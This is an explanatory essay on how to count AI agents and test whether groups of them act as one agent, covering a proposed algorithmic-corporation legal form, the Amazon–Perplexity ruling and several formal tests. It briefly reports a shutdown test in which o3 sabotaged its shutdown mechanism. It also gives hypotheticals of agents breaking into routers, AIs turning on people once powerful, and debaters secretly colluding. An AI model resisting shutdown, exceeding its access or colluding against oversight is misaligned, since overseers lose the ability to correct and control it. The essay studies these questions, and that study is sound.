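The booking business example specifies thirteen AI agents, but in practice an observer may not be able to count them. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in 2030, in which a person taps "Yes" when the Claude app offers to speed up their home internet. The Claude agent makes seventeen copies of itself. Some of them consult a service that runs on GPT-7, a cluster of small Qwen models examines nearby routers, and the household's Alexa coordinates with the rest. Three months later, the FBI comes to the door because the home network has been using other people's networks, including a defence contractor's, after some AI found weak points and entered default passwords. The Qwen models no longer exist, and the logs contain an approval from a Claude that nobody admits to running.

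The eighteen Claudes might be one agent, since they began as identical copies, or eighteen, since they have separate tasks and memories. Arbel and colleagues give six reasons why such cases are hard to settle. AI agents work in swarms, and models from rival companies cooperate. An operator can replace an agent's model, instructions and memories piece by piece until nothing of the original is left. Some instances last for seconds and others for years. Copies may inherit all of the original's history or only part of it. Finally, researchers can't reliably infer goals from a model's internal numbers or from its behaviour, since two instances may act alike while pursuing different goals.

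Whether an exact count of AI agents matters depends on what the count is for. Arbel and colleagues use "thin identity" to mean being able to link an AI's action to a human who may have to answer for it, much as banks must know who their customers are. Suppose the coordinating agent runs three copies of the support worker every Monday to clear the weekend's emails. The business then has thirteen AI agents if the copies count as one, or fifteen if they count separately. Either count works for thin identity as long as every refund can be traced to the founder.

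Thick identity is more demanding because it requires a lasting unit that has coherent goals and responds to rewards and penalties. Arbel and colleagues think the law will need it because humans often can't foresee or monitor what their AI agents do. They compare this with a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a killing spree. If the law could punish only Wal-Mart, it could not influence the employee, the one person who could easily have prevented the killings.

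An example with twins shows that whether people count as one agent has to depend on whether they share goals. In the example, Anna gets the blame for everything her twin Betty does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law should treat them as two agents. If both are content as long as either gets what she wants, punishing one won't change their plans, so the law should treat them as one. For deterrence, a shared objective is the best of the five criteria, although it is the hardest to observe.

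We have a little evidence about which unit AI models act to protect. Arbel and colleagues cite shutdown tests by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt added that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues infer from this that some models extend their concern to copies of themselves. The support is weak, because a more dramatic prompt could also change behaviour for other reasons.

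### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues propose a legal entity that would make the count unnecessary. Humans would own this algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, and AIs would run it. Like an ordinary company, it could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. It would work as follows:

1. Humans register the A-corp and disclose that they own it. A public registry lists its owners, its identifying number and the public keys with which others can check its signatures.
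2. The owners give an AI manager a master key, a secret code for signing on the A-corp's behalf. Whoever holds this key can spend the A-corp's money, agree to contracts and settle lawsuits.
3. The manager issues tokens with narrower powers to other AI agents, and can revoke them. One token might let an agent inspect network settings but not change them, while another might allow purchases of up to $100.
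4. When an AI agent tries to make a transaction, the bank or business on the other side checks the signature against the registry. If the token doesn't cover the transaction, it fails.
5. The law treats every action under a valid token as the A-corp's own. The A-corp can't argue in its defence that one of its AI agents exceeded its authority.
6. After an accident, investigators trace the token to the A-corp and its owners. Victims can sue the A-corp for everything it has. Owners normally lose only their stake, but courts can go further if they ordered the wrong, used the A-corp for fraud, mixed its funds with their own or left it with too little money.

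In the booking business, the coordinating agent could hold the master key and give the support worker a token for refunds of up to $200. A clinic's bank would check the token and would not need to know whether one copy of the worker was running or three. Web browsers already verify billions of signatures a day in a similar way, and Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise some organisations governed by software.

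The A-corp would address thin identity well wherever somebody checks the token. But in the home network case, an AI got into the neighbours' routers with default passwords, and a router that accepts a default password won't check for a token. Arbel and colleagues recognise that voluntary use would leave gaps. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car has no chance to check a token beforehand, a dishonest AI can present false credentials, and some businesses prefer not to know whom they are dealing with. Arbel and colleagues would therefore eventually require AI agents that act in public to register, and businesses to verify them.

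### Would scarce resources make it coherent?

Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to emerge without anyone designing it. Almost any goal takes money and computing power, and an AI agent can't run without computing power. They call this the resource constraint thesis. A manager that depends on an A-corp's assets for both may lose everything if it gives broad powers to an AI with different goals. So it has good reason to share the master key only with AIs it is confident have the same goals, and to give the others small, temporary powers.

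Suppose the manager is a Claude told to book a flight to Istanbul, and another Claude, told to book one to Copenhagen, asks to join. The manager might first let it research taxis to the airport, then let it book the cheapest one, and give it more power only if it proves reliable. Even an exact copy can be a risk. A Claude that wants animals to suffer less can trust a copy that wants the same, but if each wants to be the one who helps them, they compete for the same money.

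Managers will sometimes choose badly, and Arbel and colleagues rely on selection to remove the A-corps that fail as a result. If two AIs with conflicting goals both hold the master key, each will try to spend the money before the other does, and the A-corp will go bankrupt. The survivors should mostly be A-corps whose powerful members want the same thing. Lower-level AIs may want something else, but they have little power over what the A-corp does.

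This resembles how human companies form, but some of the premises are doubtful for AI. Confiscation can deter only an agent that still has something to gain from the assets. A support worker that exists for twenty minutes loses nothing if a court seizes the account next year, so the argument works better for managers with plans that stretch over years.

A deeper problem is that the assets ultimately belong to the human owner, who can withdraw the profits and close the A-corp. Arbel and colleagues concede this in a footnote. They suggest that owners might pay their AIs a kind of salary by letting them use some of the assets for their own goals. Without such an arrangement, a fine mostly hurts the owner, whom the law could already reach through thin identity. But the arrangement requires the owner to fund the coordinating agent's pursuit of goals that the owner may not share. I expect few owners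 would agree unless it made their AI agents work noticeably better.

Selection may also be slower and less precise than the argument requires. Bankruptcy removes A-corps that run out of money, which aren't necessarily the ones with conflicting goals. Investors backed Polsia despite its losses, and an owner could likewise keep funding an A-corp whose goals conflict. Arbel and colleagues built a simulation in which language models change their behaviour as legal payoffs shift. This supports the claim that AIs respond to incentives, but it doesn't test whether a group of them becomes coherent.

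Arbel and colleagues answer three objections to their argument. One is that it treats AIs as human. They reply that it requires only goal-directed behaviour, which need not come from fear or desire. This reply seems right, and it matches the behavioural definition of an agent.

Another objection is that an AI might behave well until it is powerful enough to turn on people, and that an A-corp would give it the resources to do so. They reply that an A-corp gathers its resources where authorities can see and seize them, that a legal way to prosper makes going rogue less attractive, and that other A-corps would want to protect the order they trade in. This reply is reasonable for fraud or theft but much weaker for a single catastrophic act, because authorities could seize the resources only afterwards.

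The last objection is that A-corps could come to own much of the economy and push humans aside. Arbel and colleagues answer that the profits of automation will go somewhere in any case, and that governments can tax A-corps and share out the money. Their answer assumes that voters will keep their power over governments, but part of the objection is that voters might lose it.

The A-corp also fits the booking business imperfectly. Its boundary would include the coordinating agent and the workers but leave the founder outside as an owner, even though the founder still decides what to build and what to charge. The scheme is better suited to an AI organization, which is a group of AI agents with different roles and a common goal, and which needs no human member.

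### When a platform refuses an AI agent

Outsiders can also influence what belongs to a composite agent. Donnat describes the border between the human economy and AI agents as a membrane with separate gates, such as access to banks, online platforms and computing power, which institutions can open, close or attach conditions to. If an advertising platform bans AI agents, the founder has to buy the advertisements by hand. An observer predicting the advertising then has to look at the founder's diary instead of the worker's instructions.

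Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity tested whether a platform can use anti-hacking law to keep out its own customers' AI agents. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise the assistant to do this, and Perplexity declined to use an identifier that would have let Amazon spot and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that a district judge ordered Perplexity in March 2026 to keep its AI agents out of Amazon's systems, but that the appeals court suspended the order while it heard the case.

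On August 4, the appeals court overturned the order. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's finding that the assistant is "a tool, not a person" under the statute, so the user is the one who accesses Amazon's computers. The software's design was very important to the ruling. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions and never contact Amazon directly. In September, the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block the assistant, according to *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026).

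The ruling is narrow. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that the result could differ for an AI agent with more autonomy or more direct contact with a site's servers. The booking business's workers run on rented servers and contact other companies' sites directly, so the founder can't count on the same protection. Amazon can still set rules for its users through its terms of service. The court was deciding only who accesses a computer under two statutes, so its use of the word "tool" doesn't establish whether a user and their AI agents behave as one agent.

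Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, ask who ought to have the final say. They define a delegation right as an account holder's authority to have an automated proxy use the holder's existing privileges. The account holder can revoke the delegation, and the proxy represents them rather than becoming a new customer, so it can do nothing that they couldn't do. The right covers only how somebody uses an account, so it doesn't entitle anyone to the platform's data or to unrestricted access to its systems.

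Their economic model compares three arrangements. If the platform decides, it can protect its security and other users' privacy, but it can also exploit investments that users have already made. Suppose the founder could spend $20,000 to adapt the workers to an advertising platform and save $30,000 in labour. Once the founder had spent the money, the platform could threaten to ban the workers unless it received half of the savings. Giving up half would leave the founder $5,000 worse off overall. A founder who foresees this won't invest, even though the investment would have produced a net gain of $10,000.

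If users decide, this threat disappears, but the makers of AI agents have too little reason to prevent harm to others, such as leaks of other people's data. Zhang and Xu therefore favour certified delegation. A platform could refuse an AI agent that fell short of standards for authorisation, security and record-keeping, but it could not refuse one that met them merely for being automated. In Zhang and Xu's simulations this wastes less than either alternative, but they chose the parameters for illustration, so the simulations don't measure the gain in practice. Certification would also give another outsider influence over the boundary, because the founder could rely on access only for workers that met the certifier's standards.

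## Testing whether the group behaves as one agent

Suppose the booking business spends about $9,600 on advertising every week. It may do so because that amount brings in the most profit, because the founder once typed the figure into an instruction, or because the habits of several workers happen to add up to it. All three explanations predict the same spending as long as nothing changes, so an observer has to change something and see whether the business responds as a single agent would.

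Jørgensen and colleagues turn this idea into a formal test. An observer builds a detailed model of the components and a simple model with only one agent, then checks whether both models predict the same results after a change.

### Two models of the same group

The detailed model has two kinds of variable. Object variables record what happens, such as the amount an advertising worker spends this week. Mechanism variables record how each object variable depends on its inputs. For a component that makes decisions, the mechanism is its policy, the rule for choosing what to do based on what it observes. One component's policy can depend on another's. For example, if an advertising worker becomes more cautious, the coordinating agent may check its purchases less often.

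The observer also needs a standard for calling a component an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues mostly use best response, a basic concept in game theory. Let s be a component's policy, U a utility function, and c the component's context, which includes everybody else's policies and the way the world works. Then s is a best response if no other policy would give a higher expected utility in that context:

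E[U | s, c] ≥ E[U | s′, c] for every alternative policy s′.

A component is an agent with utility function U if its policy is a best response in every context. This definition still admits empty goals, so a non-trivial agent must also behave differently in at least two contexts, c and c′, when its inputs are the same. If S is its decision,

P(S | inputs, c) ≠ P(S | inputs, c′).

A worker meets this condition if it becomes stricter about refunds once they stop leading customers to renew, but not if it refunds every claim under $50 regardless of the effect on renewals.

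The one-agent model is much smaller and might contain only the price of advertising, the demand for the software, and a business that chooses its total spending to maximise profit. To compare it with the detailed model, the observer needs two mappings. A value mapping, τ, converts results in the detailed model into results in the simple one, for instance by adding up what all the workers spend. An intervention mapping, ω, converts changes made to the detailed model into changes made to the simple one. If a search engine doubles its advertising prices, ω might convert this into a rise in the average price the business pays.

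The one-agent model passes if it agrees with the detailed model about every change y that ω can translate:

P(τ(V) after y) = P(V* after ω(y)),

where V stands for the variables of the detailed model and V* for those of the one-agent model. On the left, the observer changes the components and then summarises the result. On the right, the observer summarises the change and lets the one-agent model predict the result. The two models must also agree when nobody changes anything. A simple model that passes is a causal abstraction of the detailed one. If its single decision-maker is a non-trivial agent, the group behaves as one agent. The abstraction is strong if every possible change in the simple model corresponds to some possible change in the components.

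### A goal that neither part has

A system can pursue a goal that none of its parts has. For example, an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning (where software learns from rewards), pursues reward as a whole, but neither the actor nor the critic does. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor picks the action with the highest prediction. The critic's utility depends only on its accuracy, so correctly predicting a low reward is as good as correctly predicting a high one. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction, whether or not that prediction is true.

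Suppose that action A leads to a good state 20% of the time and action B does so 70% of the time. The chance of a reward is 60% in the good state and 10% otherwise. The expected rewards are

A: 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.20
B: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45.

An accurate critic predicts these two numbers, and the actor picks B, as a single reward-maximising agent would. If somebody swaps the effects of the two actions, the critic's predictions swap too, and the actor switches to A, as the single agent would. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the two models agree for every setting of these probabilities, so the one-agent model, which omits the critic, is a strong abstraction of the pair.

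The proof solves a problem raised in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022). Paul Christiano pointed out that a reasonable-looking diagram of an actor-critic system, with the critic as the only agent, implies that the system has no incentive to influence the state or the reward. Anyone who relied on that diagram for a safety analysis would reach the wrong conclusion. *Discovering Agents* suggests that a coarser diagram with one agent gives the right answer, but doesn't show why an analyst may use it.

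The booking business could contain a similar pair. One worker estimates how many clinics each advertisement will bring in, and another buys the advertisements with the best estimates. Neither worker's instructions would mention the goal of winning clinics, yet the two together pursue it. The proof assumes that the predictions of the critic, here the worker making the estimates, are correct after every change. If that worker still relied on last year's sales figures after the market changed, the match would no longer hold.

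### When the parts rule it out

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result in the other direction. Their Proposition 16 concerns a one-agent model that is a strong abstraction of the components. It states that the decision-maker in this model cannot be a non-trivial agent if two conditions hold:

1. Every component behind its decisions has a fixed policy, which stays the same in all contexts.
2. The value mapping keeps different inputs to the decision distinct.

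If the components always respond to the same inputs in the same way, and the summary of those inputs loses nothing, then the group also responds to the same inputs in the same way. A non-trivial agent would have to change its response in some context.

The condition about inputs rules out one kind of false alarm. Suppose a worker always refunds claims under $50, and the one-agent model records only the number of claims. If the business starts billing monthly instead of yearly, the typical claim gets smaller, and the worker refunds a larger share of claims even if the number of claims stays the same. In the model, the business seems to have become more generous, although the worker's rule hasn't changed.

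A fixed policy is harder to define for AI agents. A worker's model and instructions may stay the same for months while the notes it reads change every hour. If the notes count as an input, the worker's policy is fixed and the proposition may apply, but if they count as part of how the worker responds, its policy changes whenever they do. A founder who wanted to use the proposition to rule out an unplanned collective agent would have to settle this first, and would probably have to freeze the notes as well as the instructions. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest using such results to check safety schemes in which AI systems debate each other, because these schemes fail if the debaters secretly work together.

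A group whose members share a goal can still fail the test, depending on how they reason about each other. For example, two workers might each store customer records in either an old format or a new one. The business gains 2 if both use the new format, 1 if both use the old one, and nothing if they differ. When both use the old format, neither can improve the result by switching alone, so they may stay there. A single agent choosing both formats would always pick the new one. The detailed model therefore has two stable outcomes and the one-agent model has only one, so the pair fails the test. Jørgensen and colleagues give an abstract version of this example and show that the pair passes if each member chooses on the assumption that the other will adapt to its choice.

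### Five countries and a thousand voters

Exact agreement between two models is too much to expect of most real groups, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measure how close an imperfect one-agent model comes. They simulate five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who vote on how much their own country pollutes. Each citizen's utility is

a·q − b·q² − d·Q²,

where q is the pollution of the citizen's own country and Q is the world total. The numbers a, b and d vary from citizen to citizen. The changes they test lower a for many citizens at once, as a tax or a campaign might.

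The simple model treats each country as one agent with a utility function of the same form and its own values A, B and D. When every country plays a best response, each one pollutes

q = A/(2B) − (D/B)·Q.

A neural network learned from 1,000 random changes to translate shifts in citizens' preferences into a shift in their country's A/B. The researchers then tested the one-agent models on 500 new changes, under three ways of voting. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, citizens report their preferences, payments make honesty worthwhile, and the country picks the level with the highest total utility. Under median voting, the median vote wins, and under random dictatorship, a randomly drawn citizen decides. The baseline always predicts that pollution will stay at its levels from before the change.

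| | Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | Median vote | Random dictator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error of the baseline | 1.254 | 1.248 | 4.645 |
| Mean absolute error with countries as agents | 0.062 | 0.142 | 5.077 |
| Change in error | 95% lower | 89% lower | 9% higher |

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves result was certain in advance. The sum of the citizens' utility functions has the same form as the individual functions, so each country is exactly one agent by construction, and the remaining error comes from training the network. The median result is more interesting because nothing guarantees that a country run by median vote will behave as if it had a utility function of this form. Random dictatorship fails because the country's goal changes with each draw, so no lasting goal predicts what it will do next. The country still acts like an agent within each vote, since it does exactly what the chosen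 dictator wants.

The baseline is very weak because it ignores the change in citizens' preferences. Every change in the simulation made citizens want less pollution, so almost any model that used this fact would probably have beaten the baseline. A fairer comparison would be a statistical model that predicts pollution from the average change in preferences, without treating countries as agents.

The translation can also make anything a country does look rational, because the formula for q can be solved for a matching value, A/B = 2(q + (D/B)·Q). A network that is good enough at finding this value will fit the data whether or not countries resemble agents. The 500 new changes show that what the network learned carries over to new cases, but a network that predicted pollution directly might do just as well.

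Jørgensen and colleagues call the simulation a proof of concept and say they preferred simplicity to realism. It shows that an observer can measure how far a group is from being one agent, but it provides little evidence about real countries or companies, whose members' preferences don't fit a neat formula.

### The test on the booking business

The founder can avoid the problem of the flexible translation by writing down the one-agent model's predictions before the experiment. Suppose one worker spends $6,000 a week on search advertising and another spends $3,600 on social networks. Last year's sales show that the two kinds of advertising partly reach the same clinics. From these figures, the founder works out that a business pursuing profit should spend

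social = $6,600 − 0.5 × search.

If something forces search spending up by $1,000, a profit-seeking business will cut social spending by $500, so its total spending on the two will rise by only $500. The one-agent model assumes that the goal is profit, which may or may not be what the founder wants.

In four separate weeks, the founder changes only the search worker's instructions. The other AI workers can see the new spending in the shared notes. In the one-agent model, the new instruction is a constraint that fixes how much the business spends on search, and the business chooses the rest. The founder compares this model with a constant guess of $9,600 and a model of separate workers, in which each worker follows its own instructions and doesn't react to the others. The results below are invented.

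| Change in search spending | Actual total | One-agent model | Constant guess | Separate workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +$1,000 | $10,200 | $10,100 | $9,600 | $10,600 |
| +$2,000 | $10,500 | $10,600 | $9,600 | $11,600 |
| −$1,000 | $9,000 | $9,100 | $9,600 | $8,600 |
| −$2,000 | $8,800 | $8,600 | $9,600 | $7,600 |
| Mean absolute error | | $125 | $725 | $775 |

The one-agent model predicts far better than both the separate-workers model and the constant guess. The separate-workers model does worst because it leaves out how the rest of the business compensates for the change. Its errors would have been close to zero if the workers had ignored each other.

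A fuller model of the parts that included the coordinating agent's habit of reviewing the budget every Monday might predict spending as well as the one-agent model or better. That wouldn't be evidence against the group being one agent, since a causal abstraction is supposed to agree with an accurate model of the parts. The one-agent model is useful because it needs only one goal and one equation, while the fuller model needs every component's instructions and an account of how the components interact.

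These four weeks can't rule out that the coordinating agent follows a fixed rule, such as "offset half of any change in search spending". To test whether it follows a rule or pursues a goal, the founder has to change what the spending achieves. Suppose the social network opens a section for dentists, who rarely use search, so that the two kinds of advertising no longer reach the same clinics. Once it has had time to notice, a business that pursues profit will stop cutting social spending when search spending rises. A business that follows the rule will keep making those cuts, and is not a non-trivial agent in this respect.

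A real experiment would need more than four weeks, because advertising costs fluctuate on their own. The founder should also randomize the order of the changes. If the founder sees the higher bill and cuts the social budget by hand, the result is evidence about a group that includes the founder. To test only the AI agents, the founder must not adjust the budget during the experiment.

### Finding agents without a model to start from

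The founder in this example had to guess the goal before testing it. The method in *Discovering Agents* uses experiments to identify which variables are decisions and which are goals. Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. Their example is a mouse on ice that walks left or right to find cheese and sometimes slips the wrong way. If the ice changes so that the mouse usually slips the wrong way, a mouse that has learned this will set off away from the cheese. A rock that happens to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe got wider.

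The method is to hold every variable fixed except two, change one and see whether the other responds. Connections between variables are then cut to separate goals from means. For example, if the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops responding to the ice, which shows that it wanted the position only to get the cheese. Decisions and goals linked in this way belong to the same agent.

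By this standard, a thermostat alone is not an agent, though Dennett counted it as a borderline one. If somebody rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still turn it on when the room was cold. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Similarly, an AI worker with a frozen model and fixed instructions may not adapt, but the worker together with a coordinating agent that rewrites its instructions can.

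The experiments this method needs are hard to run because the observer must be able to set every variable, including the policies, and the agents must have a chance to learn about each change. The booking business has fifteen components, each with one decision and one policy, so the model has 30 variables. If each variable had only two settings, ruling out a single causal link by brute force would mean checking all 2²⁸ combinations of the other 28, or about 268 million. Kenton and colleagues note that faster procedures exist and that their method suits software simulations, where experiments are easy to run. A founder could run copies of the AI workers in a simulated business, but not copies of the contractor or the clinics.

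The method also wrongly assigns all the decisions of a human and a robot to one agent when the two share a utility function, because it groups decisions by the goals they serve. It would likewise merge the two workers stuck with the old file format, although they fail Jørgensen and colleagues' test for behaving as one agent. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this error and leave fixing it to later work.

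### Scoring how strongly a system pursues a goal

Agency can also be a matter of degree. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score how much better an observer predicts a system's decisions by assuming a goal than by guessing at random. For a single decision D with n options, the score of a policy π for a utility function U is

MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(D | inputs) − log(1/n)],

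where the average is over the decisions that π really makes. The model policy π_β picks each option with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always takes the best option. Trying every β allows for agents that pursue a goal clumsily.

In their example, a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does so scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, so the observer has to check whether the system is pursuing the goal or avoiding it. The score is zero for any goal that the system can't affect. It is also low for goals that are easy to reach, because success is then weak evidence of trying. A business whose only aim was to avoid bankruptcy would score low in a boom, when nearly anything it did would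 keep it solvent.

MacDermott and colleagues developed the measure for single systems, but one could apply it to the booking business by treating all its decisions as those of one policy and renewals as the goal. A high score would show that the goal predicts the decisions, but not that the workers form one agent, because twelve workers that each pursued renewals without any contact could score just as high. The score also applies only to the circumstances in which the observer measured it, and depends on which variables the observer includes. Past records aren't enough to calculate it, because the observer must be able to try other policies in the same environment.

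Examining a system's internals may reveal goals that its behaviour leaves unclear. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines probes of a model's internal representations with tests of its behaviour in altered environments and with several goals at once. A founder who rents models from vendors usually has no access to the models' internals.

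### Detecting coordination from records alone

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tests, without assuming any utility function, whether a group of AI agents is more than a collection of individuals. Ten agents, running on GPT-4.1 in the main experiment, each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and their guesses must add up to a hidden number. After each round, they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low. They can't see each other's guesses and don't know how many agents are playing. If all ten follow the same sensible strategy, they raise and lower their guesses together, and the sum keeps missing the target. They do much better if they settle into different roles.

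Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. Plain groups received only the rules and advice on strategy. In persona groups, each agent also had a persona, such as an engineer who likes classical music. The third condition added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

One of the measures compares the group with its members. Mutual information, I(X; Y), is the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. If V is the group's total error in a round, V′ its error in the next round, and Xₖ the guess of agent k, the score is

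I(V; V′) − [I(X₁; V′) + I(X₂; V′) + … + I(X₁₀; V′)].

A positive score means that the group's error provides more information about its next error than the sum of what each guess provides on its own. Riedl compared the scores with those from shuffled data to account for chance.

The evidence for such group-level structure is very strong when pooled over all 600 groups, and the typical score was above its shuffled baseline in every condition. But only about 3.5% of individual groups passed at the usual 5% threshold, which is no more than chance would produce. The measure can therefore show that groups of this kind tend to have some structure, but a founder has only one group, and the measure can hardly establish structure in a single group.

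Another measure looked at how much any three agents' guesses together reveal about the group's next error. It was around zero in plain and persona groups and clearly positive in groups instructed to think about others. Agents in those instructed groups also took on distinct roles most often. Riedl concludes that a prompt can turn a collection of agents into an integrated group. That seems to describe the statistics correctly, but the three kinds of group solved the game about equally often. A further analysis found that groups did better when their agents both shared information and complemented each other, but neither property predicted success by itself.

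The results held up fairly well with other models of similar ability, but not with the small Llama 3.1 8B, which solved the game at most 14% of the time. Agents running on Qwen3, a reasoning model, sometimes got stuck speculating endlessly about what the others were doing. All these models are much weaker than today's, and Riedl used only one game, in which the agents couldn't talk to each other.

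The comparison with separate members can also mislead in a business where agents communicate. It subtracts each agent's information separately, so it repeatedly subtracts any information they all share. If all twelve workers act on the same shared notes, the business could score below zero because it is so well coordinated. A positive score doesn't imply a goal either. The state of a traffic jam may well predict the jam's future better than the state of any single car does, but a traffic jam has no goal. Riedl notes that similar structure appears in very simple systems, such as models of contagion.

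### What each test requires

| Test | What the observer needs | What a positive result means |
|---|---|---|
| Jørgensen and colleagues | A model of the components, a proposed goal, and the ability to change some components or their surroundings | One agent with that goal predicts how the group responds to changes |
| Kenton and colleagues | The ability to set every variable, and agents that learn about each change | Some decisions adapt in order to affect a particular outcome |
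| MacDermott and colleagues | A candidate goal or set of goals, and an environment in which to try out policies | The goal predicts the decisions better than chance |
| Riedl | Records of many rounds, and a measure of the group's result | The group's past predicts its future better than its members do separately |

Of these tests, only Riedl's can run on the logs the booking business already keeps, so it makes sense to start there, as long as the founder doesn't read too much into a single score. Jørgensen and colleagues' test bears most directly on whether the business is one agent. It takes more work, but the founder can carry out a rough version by changing a few instructions.

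None of the four papers applies its test to a real group that includes a human. Including a human makes the experiments harder. AI workers can go through the same simulated week a hundred times without remembering it, but a founder remembers every trial and, having designed the experiment, knows what result to expect.

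## Working out what the group is pursuing

Even if the booking business passes the causal test, so that a model with a single decision-maker predicts how it responds to changes, the founder still doesn't know whose goal the business is pursuing. It may pursue what the founder wants, a compromise among the goals of its components, or something that none of them wants. A founder who dislikes the results needs a different remedy in each case. If the business is pursuing the founder's goals, bad results suggest bad luck or bad information. If it is pursuing a compromise, the founder can shift that compromise by changing a worker's instructions. A goal that no worker has may persist even if the founder replaces any one of them.

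### Three hypotheses and how to tell them apart

Let F be the founder's utility function, and U₁, U₂ and so on those of the other components.

| Hypothesis | What the business maximises | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The founder's goals | F | Conduct follows the founder's wishes and stays the same when a worker's goals change | The business keeps doing what the founder would reject if asked |
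| A compromise | A weighted sum of F, U₁, U₂ and so on | Giving one worker a new goal moves the business part of the way towards it | The business picks an option when every component prefers another available one |
| Something no component wants | A function that no weights can produce | The business restores an outcome that no component, tested alone, tries to bring about | The outcome doesn't return after somebody disturbs it |

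Separating the first two hypotheses requires changing one set of goals and leaving the others alone. This is awkward because the founder usually expresses a wish by rewriting the workers' instructions, which changes both. Instead, the founder can tell only the coordinating agent, in a single sentence, that dental clinics now matter most. If workers whose own instructions never mention dentists soon put them first, that is evidence that the group is pursuing the founder's goals. In the reverse experiment, a friend of the founder secretly tells the sales worker to value new sign-ups above everything else. The business will overrule that worker if it pursues the founder's goals, but will shift somewhat towards sign-ups if it pursues a compromise.

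The third hypothesis is easy to confuse with an accident. The two workers stuck with an old file format produce a result that neither wants. But if somebody switched them both to the new format together, they would stay there, because neither could gain by switching back. A business that was pursuing the old format would return to it. The actor-critic system does return to its goal, since the pair finds the reward again after somebody swaps the effects of the actions. Neither part is opposed to reward, so this is a mild case of the third hypothesis.

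### When one person decides everything

A group can pass the one-agent test just because one person makes all its decisions. In the voting simulation by Jørgensen and colleagues, a country run by a randomly drawn dictator failed the test because its goal changed with every draw. If the same citizen had decided every time, the country would have been exactly one agent with that citizen's utility function. Modeling the country as an agent would then have predicted its choices perfectly without revealing any goal beyond that citizen's own.

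If the founder personally approved every refund and code change, the business would behave as one agent because the founder does. The AI workers would add capability but no new goal. To check whether the business has a goal of its own, the founder could write down what they would do in 50 upcoming cases, seal the answers, and let the business decide without seeing them. If the founder's answers match 47 of the decisions and the best group-level goal matches the same 47, the group-level goal adds nothing. It does add something if it keeps predicting the decisions that the founder's answers got wrong.

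### Why behaviour fits more than one goal

Even a perfect record of what the business does would leave its objective open. Inverse reinforcement learning studies how to infer an agent's reward function, which scores what happens at each step, from its behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced the problem in 2000, noted that it has no unique answer. In a fixed environment, infinitely many reward functions may make the same behaviour optimal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) separates three causes:

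1. A reward that is the same for everything makes all behaviour optimal.
2. Rescaling a reward changes no decision. A business that maximises R also maximises 2R.
3. The agent may never face a choice on which two goals disagree.

An observer can discard the constant reward as an empty goal, and rescaling is harmless, but the last cause is serious. As long as happy clinics renew and unhappy ones leave, every repair and quick reply fits both the goal of keeping clinics happy and the goal of getting renewals. An observer can't tell the two apart by collecting more records of the same kind. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even when the data is infinite.

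The founder therefore has to create a situation in which the two goals lead to different actions. Suppose three clinics sign five-year contracts and then report a bug that affects nobody else. A business that wants happy clinics will fix it promptly, while one that wants renewals will leave it until the contracts have nearly run out.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a general way to describe what evidence can't determine. It treats each kind of evidence as a function that turns a reward function into data, and puts all the reward functions that would produce the same data into one set. No amount of that evidence can tell apart the reward functions in a set, but another kind of evidence may. For example, if a business always picks its favourite option, its choices show only which option it prefers. But if it makes more mistakes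 when options are close in value, and picks its favourite 60% of the time in one case and 95% in another, the percentages also show how strongly it prefers the favourite in each case.

Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on how the inferred goal will be used. Skalse and colleagues compare sources of data with the tasks the inferred reward is meant for. Either goal is good enough to predict next month's repairs. But the founder needs to know which one is right before letting the workers edit the cancellation page, because only a business that wants renewals has a reason to hide that page.

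The same problem arises in the simulation by Jørgensen and colleagues. A country's pollution is q = A/(2B) − (D/B)·Q, where Q is the world total. Suppose a country pollutes 4 when the world total is 20. It could have A/(2B) = 8 and D/B = 0.2, or it could have 14 and 0.5, which means it likes polluting more but also minds the world total more. If other countries then change and the world total falls to 16, the country will pollute 4.8 in the first case and 6 in the second. The researchers estimated D/B this way, by changing only the preferences of people in other countries. A founder can do something similar by changing the market while leaving every instruction the same.

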